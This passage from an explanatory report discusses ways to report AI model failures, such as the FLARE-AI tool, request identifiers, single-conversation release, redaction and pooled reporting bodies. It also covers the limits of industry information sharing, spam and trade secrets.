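1. She answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? A yes to the last question stops the report and brings up guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
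2. She identifies the AI system and can add her contact details.
3. She selects the kind of harm and describes what happened. Her earlier answers determine the later questions, so she doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods.
4. The software shows her the developer's policies that the failure may have broken and suggests recipients. If she has named a model, its developer is among them.
5. She downloads the report or sends it to the recipients she chooses, which can include developers, security agencies and incident databases.

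The first two answers sort reports into four types:

| | Nobody could exploit it | Someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Real-world incident | Security incident |
| No harm yet | Hazard | Vulnerability |

The applicant's report describes a real-world incident. If a recruiter had corrected the summary before it affected the applicant's score, the error would count as a hazard instead. Most developers' security forms would not accept either kind of report, but FLARE-AI does.

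The finished report is in a standard format that other organisations' software can read and convert into their own formats. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its servers by default. It scans the text for personal information, and can give developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public parts.

Longpre and colleagues had a demonstration version of FLARE-AI and commitments from several organisations to receive reports, but they have not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or helps developers deal with them faster. A developer that receives more reports might still not investigate them.

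They also defer to future work the flaws that pass through AI supply chains, which include most of the failures in the chain from the model developer to the applicant. If the applicant selects "unknown" for the model, the software has no developer to add. The report could still go to an incident database, but the database's staff would have to find out which model the employer's assistant used. The listed types of recipient also don't include application providers, although the software firm could check its own instructions first.

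### Reporting one exchange

A useful report must lead an engineer to one exchange or include a copy of it. This doesn't require the developer to keep or read everyone's conversations.

One method is for the software firm to show a request identifier beside each answer, which a user could send to the developer with a short description of the problem. Some parts of this method already exist. In *Just trying to help report errors*, Toddd describes an error message in which OpenAI told API customers to quote a request identifier if they disagreed with the rejection of a request. Toddd found no form for sending it. A reply on OpenAI's forum, apparently from its staff, recommended the support chat or email.

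The software firm would have to save and display the identifier, and the developer would have to build a form that accepts it. One reply from an assistant may involve several requests, perhaps to different developers' models, so the software firm would need to keep track of every request. In the hiring example, the employer would also have to include the identifier in the rejection letter, because the applicant never sees the assistant.

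An identifier is useful only while someone still has a record of the exchange. By the time the mattress buyer complained, a 30-day log could have expired, and under zero data retention (ZDR) the developer would have nothing to look up. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS would have to agree to search for the record.

The software firm could also let users release a single conversation by adding a button labelled "Send this conversation to the company that made the model", then showing them exactly what it would send. This could work under ZDR if the firm had kept its own copy or the conversation was still open. The copy would be a new report that the user had chosen to send, but the contract should make clear that the developer may store it.

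The user's consent doesn't cover the software firm's instructions or other people's personal data. The button could send only the user's messages, the assistant's replies and a reference to the instructions. If the developer couldn't reproduce the fault, it could ask the software firm for the instructions themselves. The customer-held storage systems that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 could make this easier, because the customer already has the exchange and can decide what to release.

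Redaction reduces the risk further. Software could remove names, addresses and account numbers, and the user could check the result before sending it. But removing dates from a CV might also remove the cause of the mistake. The software firm could then send a fictional CV instead.

A fourth option is for a neutral body to collect reports about many products. Dai and colleagues compare three possible organisers of a reporting system. The developer knows when it changed the model and can repair it, but may ignore inconvenient reports. A business that uses the product, such as a hospital, can press its supplier for changes. An outside body knows less about the product but can use publicity or legal pressure.

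Two American systems show why the body should do more than forward complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond to them. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from insights in its complaint database, although outside researchers have found patterns in it. The US vaccine reporting system is instead used to look for side effects that occur unusually often. After doctors noticed heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of the system's reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

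An AI reporting body could do both if it knew which products share a model. Application providers could tell it this in confidence, and a shopper would then only have to name the shop for the body to find the developer.

| Method | Who would have to build it | What remains possible under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | The application provider and the developer or cloud host | The developer can't retrieve the text |
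| Release of one conversation | The application provider adds a button, and the developer accepts the reports | The user can send a copy if one still exists |
| Redaction | The application provider, with a final check by the user | The same |
| Pooled reports | A government or nonprofit, with model names from application providers | The body can count and compare reports, but can't recover missing exchanges |

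### What developers tell each other

Developers already have an organised way to share some warnings. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with an information-sharing agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed. The Forum's slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, list three kinds of information that it shares. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes them as:

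- exploitable flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats to access or manipulate models without permission
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

A model that misreads a returns table doesn't fit any of these categories well. The first includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", but only if someone can exploit them. The Forum also has no role in compulsory incident reporting.

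The slides list "industry" among those who share information but don't mention application providers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the agreement as one between the Forum's member firms and says it is unclear how the firms use it in practice. A software firm that finds a fault therefore has no obvious way to warn other companies through the Forum.

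The Forum has a reason to be cautious about expanding. In its slides, it warns against designing information sharing that accidentally triggers legal reporting duties. If the Forum began passing on users' complaints, its members might worry that each one would start another legal deadline.

### Spam, secrets and misplaced blame

A public reporting channel would attract spam and some malicious reports. A software firm could invent faults in a competitor's assistant, or an angry customer could send the same complaint hundreds of times. Anthropic already reserves the right to stop processing notices from people who repeatedly submit clearly unfounded ones, after a warning. Staff could also use a valid request identifier to confirm that the exchange took place, as long as someone still had a record of it, but they would still need to check a sample of reports to see whether the answers were wrong.

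Security researchers who tested FLARE-AI warned that near-identical reports could flood it, and suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning. The software should also count how many different users sent each set of matching reports, so that repeated reports from one customer aren't mistaken for reports from many.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle for the companies between the developer and the user. From a direct report, the developer could learn how the software firm's product works or that the firm has broken the developer's rules. OpenAI keeps reports sent through its form confidential between itself and the reporter, so the firm might learn of a complaint only when OpenAI acts on it. Sending the firm a copy would let it correct mistakes and investigate its own software. The reporter should be able to refuse to share the report with the firm, since a job applicant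 or an employee might fear retaliation.

Many users would also blame the model for faults in the application. They usually can't tell the difference, but a body that pools their reports often could, even if the users don't know what a model is. Suppose it receives 60 complaints that one shop's assistant gave the wrong return period. The shop probably has an outdated policy page or a faulty instruction. If the 60 complaints instead concern 25 unrelated shops whose assistants use the same model, and similar shops that use other models have almost no complaints, the model is a much more likely cause, unless the 25 shops also share a software supplier.
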